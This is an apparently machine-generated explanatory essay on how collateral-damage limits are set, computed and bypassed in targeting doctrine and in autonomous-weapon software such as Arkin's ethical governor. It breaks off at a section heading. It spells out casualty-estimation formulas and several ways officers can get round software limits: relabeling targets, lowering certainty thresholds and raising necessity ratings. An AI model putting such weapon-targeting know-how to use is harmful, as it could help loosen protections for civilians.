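# Collateral-damage bypass procedures in lethal autonomous weapons and who may approve them

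## Collateral-damage limits, approval authority and what counts as a bypass

Collateral damage is the incidental death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, caused by an attack on a military target. Armed forces estimate it before many strikes, and some set a collateral-damage limit, a level of estimated civilian harm above which a strike is forbidden or needs a higher commander's approval. Engineers can write the same limit into the software of a weapon that picks its own targets. The limit then becomes a constraint, a machine-readable rule that forbids or requires an engagement under stated conditions. A command-level bypass is an authorized act that raises, suspends or removes a constraint so that the weapon may do what its software would otherwise block.

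In a hypothetical case, a drone with one guided bomb circles above a village. Its camera picks up a truck, which the onboard software labels a military vehicle with a certainty score of 0.92. The truck stands against the wall of an occupied house. A planning tool forecasts three civilian casualties if the bomb hits the truck, but the limit for the operation is one. The absence of a pilot on board changes little here. In a letter that Manes (2010) put before a US court, a Defense Department lawyer wrote that US forces generally treat weapons fired by drones like weapons fired by other aircraft.

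### The law, the orders and the number

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, apply to an attack on the truck. According to Outlook India's explainer on autonomous weapons, attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians, avoid attacks that they expect to cause excessive incidental harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. Distinction allows an attack on the truck if it is a military objective, and forbids one aimed at the house so long as nobody uses the house for fighting. Proportionality requires weighing the three expected casualties against the military advantage of destroying this truck. That advantage is greater if the truck is a launcher about to fire rockets at a town than if it is an empty vehicle, but the law gives no formula for comparing it with civilian harm. Precautions might mean waiting for the truck to drive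 off or choosing a smaller bomb.

The crew cannot determine from any of these rules whether 0.92 is good enough. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the certainty an attacker needs as a single threshold, "certain enough". The number of people indoors and the truck's importance to the enemy are also uncertain, and the proportionality judgment depends on estimates of both.

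Military units must follow rules of engagement as well as the law. These orders set when, where, against whom and with what force a unit may fire, and they can be stricter than the law. For example, a commander might forbid all bombing beside occupied houses after dark.

Someone has to identify the truck before anyone can estimate casualties. The US Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for American strike planners, defines positive identification as one based on observing and analyzing a target's characteristics, by means that include visual recognition, electronic sensing and friend-or-foe systems. The label and score from the drone's software are a machine-reported identification, which can inform a positive identification but not settle it. The Joint Staff makes the large US regional and functional headquarters responsible for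 setting identification procedures, and it treats identification as mainly the task of someone other than the analyst who estimates the damage. In practice, the estimate depends on the identification, because the Joint Staff's definition of collateral damage covers only persons and objects that would not be lawful military targets. Whoever decides who is a fighter therefore also decides who is counted.

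A collateral-damage estimate is a forecast that planners make before a strike. The Joint Staff's method assumes that weapons work as intended and deliberately leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as a cyclist on a village road. In its instruction, the Joint Staff also calls estimates "perishable". Planners can recalculate an estimate when conditions change, but this is a harder problem for a weapon that carries a figure computed before launch, which would be out of date if a family had since returned to a house near the target.

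American planners compared the collateral-damage estimate with the noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. When the estimate exceeded it, the headquarters had to send the target up to the Secretary of Defense or the President for review, unless the rules of engagement delegated that decision. Exceeding the value thus changed the approval authority, the person empowered to permit a given strike or one that exceeds a limit, but did not forbid the strike. The Joint Staff added that planners should not use the method as the sole justification for holding up fire on a lawful target. French doctrine is similar. CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine center, describes estimation as "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework".

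Software can turn such a threshold from a rule about who decides into a ban. If the code blocks a strike whenever the casualty estimate exceeds one, a senior officer can no longer approve it, as the paper procedure allowed. A bypass restores that decision, which is a serious argument for building one. But the argument applies only to limits set by policy. The Joint Staff presents its method as a way to accommodate limits that the US government imposes beyond what the law requires, and states that the method does not change any legal obligation. If three casualties are excessive for an empty truck, the strike is unlawful whatever the rank of the officer who approves it.

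People disagree about whether a fixed number is worth having. The US military dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without one there is no "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable civilian casualties. The Pentagon maintains that its estimation process is rigorous.

### Autonomous weapons and software that only recommends

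The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the American forces, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition, Outlook India reports. Flying without a pilot or navigating when an enemy jams the satellite signal does not by itself make a weapon autonomous in this sense.

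The drone over the village is remotely piloted if a pilot at a distant console finds the truck and releases the bomb. If software finds and labels the truck and proposes a strike, but the weapon cannot fire until an officer approves that engagement, the software supports targeting and there is a human in the loop. The drone is autonomous if the crew sent it up the valley to find and bomb military trucks and it selects this one by itself. It is still autonomous with a human on the loop, which means the weapon fires unless a supervising person stops it.

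Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on how precisely the crew described the target. In the Department of Defense's terms, a weapon that attacks a particular formation of tanks chosen by an operator is only semi-autonomous, while an order to attack any tank of a certain model leaves the selection to the weapon. The distinction is still disputed. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes the difference between supervised and unsupervised systems as one of degree, and gives the example of a sentry gun that picks its own targets while it is on but that a commander can switch off at will. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, regards the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

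Most of the public evidence concerns software that recommends targets. The Pentagon says its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Israel's military likewise says that analysts identify targets, authorized officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. A Russian drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026, may be a recent exception. According to Outlook India's account of a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone to the station and onboard software then chose the precise target, which investigators believe was a set of propane tanks. The finding is based on wreckage and information from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

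Evidence about software that recommends targets can show how high commanders set a collateral-damage limit and how carefully they check the software's labels. It is a poor guide to what a weapon does after someone lifts a constraint inside it, because a person still decides whether to act on a recommendation. Raising the limit for a drone that only recommends strikes changes what an officer may approve, whereas raising it for an autonomous drone can lead the drone to bomb a house while nobody is watching it.

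### Four acts that go by the name of override

Writers on these weapons use "override" for quite different acts, and technical usage doesn't settle the meaning. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), a proposal for coded safety switches on lethal weapons, has a "by-pass" rule and an "override" rule, but neither allows the weapon to take a forbidden shot. Under the by-pass rule, the weapon notes a new code and keeps following the earlier one. The override rule switches off an action that is not yet complete.

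A veto is a human order that halts an engagement the software would allow. It is not a bypass, because it adds a human restriction to the ones already in the code. The Department of Defense uses "override" to mean a veto when it describes weapons whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. In the village, a supervisor sees a child at the window and cancels the attack. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) points out that she may have very little time to do so. The paper calls for guidelines on when a human can override, because holding back is also a disadvantage against an enemy whose own weapons do not stop.

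The clearest bypass is permitting a shot that the software has blocked. Suppose a drone's software estimates three civilian casualties against a limit of one and blocks the bomb. A colonel reviews the image, concludes that the truck is about to launch rockets into a crowded town, and releases the weapon. The limit applies again to the next target. A designer could require two-key authorization for this kind of bypass, so that two authorized people must each act before the bomb can be released.

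One sentence in the Department of Defense's directive comes close to such a release. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within its operational constraints and as the commander and operator intend, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". The directive's sentence does not specify whether that input may allow the weapon to exceed a collateral-damage limit, or how senior the person giving it must be. By contrast, *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a research framework, which uses language models to direct networked military equipment, that prohibits such overrides. One of its critical rules is that operator instructions cannot override safety constraints or rules of engagement.

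*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes classes of engagement in which force is available only if a separate legal check for each designated officer returns an "allow" verdict. Requiring several approvals in this way is not a bypass, because it makes firing harder and sets no rule aside.

Raising a limit for a period covers more than approving a single shot. Suppose the colonel raises the limit from one to five until midnight. The drone may now bomb the truck, and any other target with an estimate of five or below, without asking again. Such a change is a bypass only if it loosens the limit, since lowering it is an ordinary tightening of orders. Setting the limit before launch is planning. *Meaningful human command* (2023), for example, proposes an "advance control directive" in which the commander records authorized mission types, risk preferences and lines of responsibility. A limit fixed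 there would be the baseline from which a later bypass departs. There is a similar precedent among human planners. According to Defense Daily, Lloyd Austin, the US general who later became defense secretary, had a reputation for giving flexibility to field commanders held back by a cut-off value.

Raising the limit has the wider effect, because one approval covers strikes on houses that nobody has yet seen. It also changes which results count as mistakes. The Department of Defense counts as an "unintended engagement" the use of force that causes unacceptable collateral damage, beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If the limit is one casualty, a strike that causes three breaches the orders. After the colonel's change, the same strike complies with them, and of those three standards only the law of war could still prohibit it.

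The remaining act keeps the limit unchanged but replaces the machine's identification of the target with a human's. Suppose the software labeled the truck a civilian water carrier and therefore blocked the shot, and an officer with a scout's report changes the label to "rocket launcher." The rule against attacking civilian vehicles remains in the code but no longer applies to this truck. The new label is in effect a bypass because it allows a shot that the software had blocked. Relabeling a military truck as civilian would work as a veto because it would block the shot.

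An officer can use the same edit to correct a fact or to get around a limit without changing it. If the scout is right, the officer has only corrected a fact, and nobody would want a weapon that ignores better information. But if the officer relabels the three people in the house as fighters, the estimate drops from three to zero, and a log that records only estimates and limits will show a strike well within the rules.

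In all of these cases, an act is a command-level bypass only if the person has the authority to take it. If an operator enters a false label on his own initiative, or an intruder changes the limit, that is a breach, even though it also gets around the constraint.

### What is public

Published accounts of a bypass in weapon software appear to be limited to papers and proposals. No known public document describes such a procedure in a fielded autonomous weapon, but secrecy makes this weak evidence that none exists. The Joint Staff marked its 2015 instruction as not approved for public release, although the text has since become public, and Defense Daily describes the later version as classified. The Pentagon also revised its general targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it; NDTV reported that only the outdated 2018 edition was publicly available.

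Claims about fielded weapons are therefore inferences from related sources, each with its own limits. Strike manuals record the collateral-damage limits that human planners apply. A prototype can show that a bypass is technically possible, but not that an army uses one. Weapons policy sets conditions for approving a system but leaves out much of how the system works. Investigations of past accidents document what crews did with real machine identifications, usually in older air-defense systems. Wartime reporting covers raised limits in current conflicts but depends heavily on what officials and soldiers tell journalists. Experiments can isolate how people respond to a machine's advice, but without the danger or the chain of command. Legal analysis relies on rules that states wrote for human attackers.

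## What strike manuals say about limits and who may exceed them

The Joint Staff's 2015 instruction is the most detailed public account of how American planners estimate civilian harm and when they must refer a strike to a higher commander. It governs individual strikes, not the approval of weapon types, which is a separate process. A 2009 Joint Staff briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, lists an earlier edition of the instruction beside both Joint Publication 3-60, the general US doctrine on targeting, and a procedure for reviewing politically sensitive targets. Allies could obtain the 2015 text for combined operations but could not pass it on. CICDE's French manual has a similar structure, starting with the law of armed conflict and then setting out a method of estimation.

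The Joint Staff reduces the American method to five questions that planners must answer before an attack:

1. Have we positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties do we expect?
5. Is that harm excessive for the military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a higher commander to decide?

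Software could compute an answer to the fourth question, but the fifth is much harder to encode because it combines a legal judgment with a rule about rank.

### No-strike lists

A no-strike list names sites and other entities that planners must treat as protected, either because the law requires it or because an attack would damage relations with allies or the local population. The Joint Staff sorts the sites into two categories. The more sensitive one includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, prisons, dams and plants that could release toxic chemicals. The other covers houses, markets, power stations, food stores and similar civilian facilities.

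The regional commander approves the list. Unless a higher authority decides otherwise, only that commander or a designated representative may change an entry's status, while the Secretary of Defense or the President may modify the categories. If fighters start storing weapons in a school, the school can lose its protection. The headquarters then gives it a second database record with a "hostile" category code, moves it to a target list, and logs the time and the reason. A hospital keeps its protection until the enemy has ignored a warning.

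The original no-strike code stays in the database alongside the new one. A weapon programmed not to attack anything with a no-strike code would therefore not attack a school, even if commanders had formally cleared it for attack. The weapon's designers would have to decide which code takes precedence and who may enter the new one.

The instruction also contains a bypass. Troops may attack a listed site before anyone updates the lists if they are taking fire from it, or if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using it for a military purpose and the strike cannot wait. The Secretary of Defense can expressly limit this authority. The paragraph sets no level of certainty for "confirms", which would matter a great deal if the intelligence were a label from a drone's software.

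### Five levels of estimation

Before a strike on a lawful target, planners estimate collateral damage in up to five levels. The first four depend mainly on distance. Each weapon has a collateral effects radius, which combines the reach of its warhead with the distance by which it may miss. Planners draw this radius around the target and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise, it is "high" and they go to the next level, where they assume a more restricted form of attack. A "high" at any of these four levels does not yet require a more senior officer's approval.

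The miss distance has two parts. CE90 is the radius around the aimpoint within which 90 percent of the weapons should land. TLE90 is the radius within which the target's true position should lie 90 percent of the time. The total error is

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

so a delivery error of 6 meters and a location error of 8 meters give a total of 10 meters.

At **Level 1**, the analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. If either confirmation is missing, the process stops. The analyst also checks whether the target serves civilians as well as the enemy's forces, as a power station might. Such a dual-use target always needs a casualty estimate at Level 5. Planners draw the radius only after these checks. It is wide enough to cover almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory, so a "low" result leaves the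 choice of weapon open.

Planners search that circle on imagery that should be no more than 90 days old. The Joint Staff's 2009 edition extended the period to 180 days if nothing indicated a change in the area. By 2015 the Joint Staff required the joint force commander or a formally designated representative to approve this small bypass of the 90-day limit.

**Level 2** assumes a precision-guided weapon but does not specify which one. Unguided bombs and artillery skip this level.

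At **Level 3**, planners specify the warhead and the fuze. A delay fuze can bury the warhead before it explodes, which reduces the spread of fragments and shrinks the radius, although the crater still throws out debris. If an outdoor civilian site, such as a park, lies within the radius, planners must produce a casualty estimate.

**Level 4** assumes that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is that the blast will collapse the building on them. The radius now depends on the building's construction, and the tables give an average value for unidentified structures. With few exceptions, bombs must explode below ground or inside the target building. Planners may measure to the nearest building or to the weakest one, and choosing the weakest can produce a higher casualty estimate later. The Joint Staff lets the analyst choose but requires the analyst to be consistent and to note the assumptions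 for the commander.

"Low" still allows some risk of serious injury. In the first three levels, the threshold is a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound to a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform on open ground, so a farmer just outside the circle could face a risk of nearly one in ten. At Level 4, the threshold is less than 1 percent fractional structural damage from blast.

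**Level 5** produces the number of casualties. Planners calculate it separately for each affected building:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The population figure comes from regional tables that list building types, with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Better local information can replace it. The casualty factor is 1.0 for outdoor sites in the hazard area and for buildings close to the explosion, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer ring of the circle touches. Planners add up the results and round up to a whole number.

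They also count human shields whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there, and anyone whose status is unknown. They exclude voluntary shields, because the Joint Staff regards them as taking part in the fighting.

Only Level 5 can end in a final "high" rating, which happens when the day, night and special-event estimates all exceed the cut-off value. The target then normally has to go to Washington for review. Some sensitive targets need higher-level review regardless of the estimate, for example when a strike risks widening the war.

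### The truck, worked through

Suppose the drone over the village finds the truck at two in the morning. The distances, building sizes and population figures in this example are invented because the US military keeps its weapon tables on a classified network.

The software reports a military vehicle with a score of 0.92. An intelligence officer compares the image with other sources and confirms that it is a truck-mounted rocket launcher, which the rules of engagement allow the unit to attack. The truck is not on the no-strike list, but the houses around it are, in the less sensitive category. At Level 1, the 900-meter radius covers the whole village. At Level 2, the radius is 300 meters and still covers forty houses. The planners choose a small guided bomb with a delay fuze, which reduces the radius to 60 meters at Level 3. Everyone nearby is asleep indoors, so Level 4 applies, and the bomb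 must bury itself in the ground before it explodes. This reduces the radius to 15 meters, but the truck is touching one house and is 10 meters from another. The result has been "high" at all four levels, so the planners turn to the casualty worksheet.

| | Affected area (sq ft) | Casualty factor | Night, 4 people per 1,000 sq ft | Day, 1 person per 1,000 sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House touching the truck | 500 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
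| House across the lane | 600 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| Rounded up | | | 3 | 1 |

If the limit is one, the night estimate exceeds it and the day estimate does not. The planners rate the target "5 Low" and mark it "Day attack only", and the commander who normally approves strikes in the area can authorize one after sunrise. If the truck is about to fire its rockets, that commander cannot wait and has to ask a higher headquarters for permission to accept three expected casualties. Moving the aimpoint away from the wall might reduce the night estimate, but if it halved the affected area of the first house and left the second unchanged, the total would fall to 1.6, which rounds up to two, still over the limit.

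If the limit is zero, both estimates exceed it. The same truck is then rated "5 High", and the decision goes to Washington unless it has been delegated. Because planners round up, almost any target beside a house that is never empty must be referred to a higher authority when the limit is zero.

When troops have no time to complete a worksheet, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a field estimate of collateral damage, typically by voice. The Joint Staff calls this a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. It wants a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain, and it normally rules out Level 4 analysis. The method also does not limit a commander's right of self-defense, so units under fire can shoot back without first working through the levels.

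### What the estimate leaves out

Besides weapon failures and unpredictable passers-by, the method omits secondary explosions, such as those from a hidden weapons store. According to Defense Daily's report on the military's own investigation, an American guided bomb with a delayed fuze killed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul, Iraq, on March 17, 2017, and set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

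The instruction does not require an estimate for tank guns, or for guns and rockets of up to 105 mm that aircraft fire directly at a target, though the law of war still applies to these weapons. A drone armed only with a machine gun would presumably be exempt too, so its software would have no official casualty estimate to compare with a limit.

The Joint Staff says in a footnote that most collateral-damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The collateral-damage estimate cannot catch this error. If the truck in the village is really a water carrier, the estimate for the two houses stays the same. It leaves out the driver because the planners took him for a fighter, so even a casualty limit of zero would not protect him. An autonomous weapon therefore needs reliable target identification even if its casualty limit is strict.

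The population figures can also be poor. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who now advises the Dutch organization PAX, told Defense Daily that his team used old census data for Iraq in 2003. He also said that the military never checked its forecasts against actual deaths, because it had stopped ground investigations in 2015. The Pentagon replied that it was generally impractical to provide statistics on the effectiveness of a single estimation tool. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and pointed to differences between predicted and actual harm. His objection is strong, because without such a comparison nobody can tell whether a limit of five means about five people or about fifteen.

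### The cut-off value, campaign by campaign

The cut-off value goes back to a strike that American commanders called off. Retired Air Force Colonel Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell at the time, told Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar outside his house on October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A lawyer at US Central Command in Florida refused permission to strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians, though Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, and Omar drove away.

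According to Gersten, Central Command met some months later to agree on limits in advance. A general with a limit of six and an estimate of four could then go ahead without arguing further with lawyers. In his account, the limits gave commanders permission to strike as well as protecting civilians. Gersten still disliked fixed limits because he thought they could not allow for the confusion and speed of combat.

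For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the best-supported threshold for seeking higher approval is 30 expected civilian deaths. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up*, Garlasco recalls that planners could proceed with a strike on Saddam Hussein if they expected up to 29 civilian deaths, but at 30 they had to ask President George W. Bush or Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Defense Daily also gives 30. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009), an opinion column, puts the threshold for Rumsfeld's personal approval at 50 and cites a July 2003 disclosure by the chief US commander as its source for the policy. Garlasco's figure carries more weight because he worked on targeting for that war, but neither account reproduces the order itself.

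Casualty limits in the war against the Islamic State varied with the target. During much of the Obama administration, the limit was zero for most targets, according to Defense Daily. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in that campaign, said the limit was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. A former official quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* described tiers for Syria, in which the number of expected casualties determined what level of commander had to approve a strike. BuzzFeed News also reported that military personnel often set the limit subjectively.

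Defense Daily dates the loosening of these rules to the end of 2016, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (April 2016) quotes officials on an earlier change. Some areas already had a limit of 10 civilian casualties by then. The limit varied with the time, the location and the value of the targets, and the riskiest missions needed White House approval. The officials also said that crews steered laser-guided bombs away from a target if civilians came too close, which in effect let them cancel a strike after release.

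The numbers from these campaigns are not strictly comparable. The Joint Staff's formula estimates casualties, while several of the accounts speak of deaths.

### After the cut-off value

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it dropped the values in 2018 because it did not find them "either effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero went well beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, which gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians and that commanders far from the population needed such a check. Neither man gave figures in the article. Garlasco thought the value had served little purpose as long as nobody tested the estimates, which is a reason to test them as well as a reason to drop the limit.

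Doctrine dropped the value, but later operations may still have used one. The 2015 method already left the figure to each operation's rules of engagement, which are often secret. The method's successor is classified, so outsiders cannot see when a strike must now be referred to a higher commander.

Garlasco said that "civilian harm mitigation" had replaced the cut-off value, by which he meant a cycle of training, planning teams, casualty tracking, investigations and payments to victims. These measures can make strikes safer over time, but none of them sets a threshold above which an officer must seek permission for a particular attack.

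Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since overseen the dismantling of Pentagon efforts to reduce civilian harm. Hegseth advocates "maximum lethality" and has complained about "stupid rules of engagement". He announced a new command for autonomous warfare at a congressional hearing in April 2026. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch responded that a sole focus on lethality was "inherently incompatible with civilian protection" and called for safeguards to assess proportionality and to distinguish civilians from fighters.

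Deptula had made a fuller argument for loosening limits than Hegseth does in the slogans Common Dreams quotes. If strict rules do lengthen a war, they may lead to civilian deaths that no strike estimate records. That argument is about how high a limit should be, and it doesn't justify getting rid of the people who track casualties, since their records would help show whether Deptula is right.

Common Dreams identifies no order that lowers the rank needed to approve a strike, and losing civilian-harm staff would not lower it by itself. The rules of distinction and proportionality still bind commanders however the Pentagon changes its own policies, but a commander without a cut-off value or a civilian-harm team has less help recognizing an attack that would cause excessive harm.

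### Approval in practice

Gersten's recollections of 2015 and 2016 suggest how approval worked in practice. He told Defense Daily that when a strike needed a value of 14 or 15, he would first go to his superior, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland. Eventually MacFarland told him to stop calling and ask Central Command directly. Gersten said he then woke its commander, Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. Something similar may have happened in Iraq. Business Insider cites a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn, who found that officials almost always approved strikes on high-value targets at the 2003 threshold.

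A record like this could mean that officers asked only when they had a strong case. The need to ask may have discouraged weak requests, and nobody counted the strikes that commanders never proposed. But Gersten understood Austin to be telling him to use his own judgment of proportionality. This is one officer's memory, without Austin's side of the conversation. If Washington had delegated the decision to Austin, the calls followed the manual, and a log of approvals would name Austin every time, even though Gersten, by his own account, made the judgment.

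## How software designs encode the limits and an override

Strike manuals rely on officers to notice that an estimate exceeds a limit and to refer the strike to a higher commander. If a weapon picks its own targets, its software has to compare the estimate with the limit, block the shot if the estimate is too high, and give someone a way to override the block. Two prototypes from Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology show how a program could do this. The ethical governor checks each attack that a weapon's control software proposes. The responsibility advisor briefs the people who send the weapon out and handles their overrides.

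The US Army Research Office funded both. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) described the aim as an artificial "conscience" that limits a robot's actions according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin's team ran the prototypes in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. The simulations used hypothetical weapon data and damage limits.

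### What a constraint contains

The governor sits between the control software and the hardware that aims and fires. Its name comes from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe bounds. When the control software proposes a lethal action, the governor either passes it on or replaces it with a harmless one. If it blocks the action, it reports which rule the action would have broken to the mission-planning software and the operator.

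Each constraint is a small record with several fields. The prototype's rule on cultural sites looks like this:

| Field | Use | Entry for cultural sites |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Forbids or requires an attack | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Turns the rule on or off for a mission | Active |
| Description | Explains the rule to people | Bans attacks on cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
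| Logical form | States the condition that the program tests | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

A further field sorts the constraints by legal principle, such as proportionality or military necessity, so that the program can apply them in order.

The description bans attacks on cultural property, but the much broader logical form bans attacks near it. The logical form also has no exception for a site that the enemy is using for a military purpose, although the Joint Staff's manual provides for that case. Whoever turned the sentence of law into code made these choices. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, accordingly place great responsibility on those who write the rules of engagement for such weapons and those who translate them into code.

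The weapon may attack a target only if doing so breaks no prohibition and the mission rules contain an obligation that covers the target, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged." Arkin and his coauthors want an explicit obligation because it makes clear what the operator has authorized the weapon to attack.

The governor keeps constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply to every mission, and short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current one. The design requires two-key authorization to change long-term memory but specifies no such condition for short-term memory. If headquarters sets a limit of one civilian casualty for an operation, that limit would belong in short-term memory. The limit that matters most to civilians near the target would therefore have weaker protection against changes, though it makes sense to guard the law more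 closely than policy.

### From a certainty score to a permitted attack

The weapon's perception software assigns each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty score. Someone has to set a threshold for each class before the operation. The truck in the village, with its score of 0.92, passes if the threshold for a military vehicle is 0.90 but fails if it is 0.95. If the truck fails, the drone could maneuver for a better view instead of attacking.

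The governor applies its checks in a fixed order:

1. People have authorized the weapon to use lethal force and accepted responsibility, and there is a military need for the attack.
2. The certainty score reaches the threshold.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies.
5. The program can find a weapon and a release point with an acceptable level of collateral damage.

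The program's response to a failed check depends on why the check failed. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the program reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and tells friendly troops to take the person prisoner. If another prohibition applies, the weapon holds its fire, reports the problem and looks for another plan. If the only reason is that the weapon has no obligation to attack, it continues its mission.

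An officer could bypass the machine-reported identification by lowering its threshold, without editing any prohibition. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the drone has rejected the truck. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 releases that attack, along with attacks on every other vehicle that scores between the two values. The bypass would last for the rest of the mission, even though the list of constraints looks unchanged.

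The checks also depend on what the sensors detect. Before each decision, the program writes statements about the scene, such as "Target is within the kill zone" or "Target is near a medical facility", and tests the constraints against them. If no sensor or map shows the medical facility, the ban on attacking near it has no effect. The governor can therefore block an attack on a recorded hospital but permit one on an improvised clinic in a private house. The design assumes that machines will eventually identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle, but the simulations supplied those identifications instead of testing whether machines could make them.

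### The search for an acceptable attack

The program applies the collateral-damage limit only at the last check. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would work. It rejects positions that would break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the "carnage", which covers structural damage and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. It keeps the position with the lowest total. If the carnage is still too high for the importance of the target, the program switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack.

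The invented weapon data show how hard the trade-off between mission success and civilian safety can be. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, a chain gun has a 2 percent chance of success and endangers civilians within 1 foot of the impact. A Hellfire missile has a 20 percent chance of success and endangers civilians within 20 feet. For the GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb, the figures are 90 percent and 2,000 feet.

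The search stops at the first weapon that produces an acceptable result. It finds the least harmful way to use that weapon but does not compare it with the weapons further down the list, so it could choose a bomb with low expected damage when a missile would have caused none. To answer the Joint Staff's question about less harmful weapons, the program would have to keep searching after finding a permissible attack.

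Whether expected collateral damage is "too high" depends on a table that rates the target's military necessity from 1 to 5 and the expected damage as none, low, medium or high. At level 1, the program may attack only if it expects no collateral damage. Level 2 allows up to low damage, levels 3 and 4 up to medium, and level 5 up to high. These values are hypothetical too, and Arkin's team did not offer them as a standard for real operations.

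American limits against the Islamic State also rose with the target's value, but even the figure Gersten gave for Osama bin Laden was a limit, whereas level 5 has none. The law forbids excessive harm even when a target is extremely important, so a real table would need at least one more check at the top.

The table also creates another way around the limit. If an officer raises the truck's necessity rating from 2 to 5, the program may accept high collateral damage even though nobody has changed a constraint, a casualty estimate or a certainty threshold. The new rating may be justified if the truck is about to fire rockets at a town. Either way, whoever assigns the rating holds much of the approval authority, and a useful log would have to record that person's name and reasons.

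### The convoy and the taxi

One simulation applied the search to an attack on a small enemy convoy. An unmanned aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, with orders to attack certain enemy forces inside designated kill zones. The necessity rating was 2. A hospital stood a short distance west of the convoy, a heavily populated apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south.

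The convoy passed the first four checks. It was in the kill zone, no prohibition protected it, and the mission rules required the aircraft to attack enemy convoys. The program then searched for a release point for the GBU-12. One candidate point would have put the hospital inside the area of structural damage, violating the prohibition on harming medical facilities. The program also had to avoid the apartment building, because damage to it would have exceeded the limit for a target of this importance. It found a point that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. That counted as low collateral damage, and the governor permitted the attack.

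People accepted the possible deaths in the taxi in advance, when they rated the convoy's necessity at 2 and allowed low damage at that level, and nobody approved those deaths individually. Unlike the Joint Staff's old procedure, the table has no step for referring a strike to a higher authority. It also uses the vague term "low" instead of a casualty figure, even though a taxi may hold only a driver or a family of five.

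A strike can also leave a building intact but endanger the people inside. In the sample data, the GBU-12 has a structural damage radius of 500 feet and a civilian danger radius of 2,000 feet. A hospital 1,000 feet from the impact would therefore count as undamaged, but its patients would still be inside the danger area. The walls might protect them, but an estimate would have to account for that explicitly.

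In a second simulation, the aircraft found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack before any damage estimate because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. Arkin and his coauthors based the scene on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. An officer who thought the rule too broad for the case would have needed an override to attack.

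### Permission to fire

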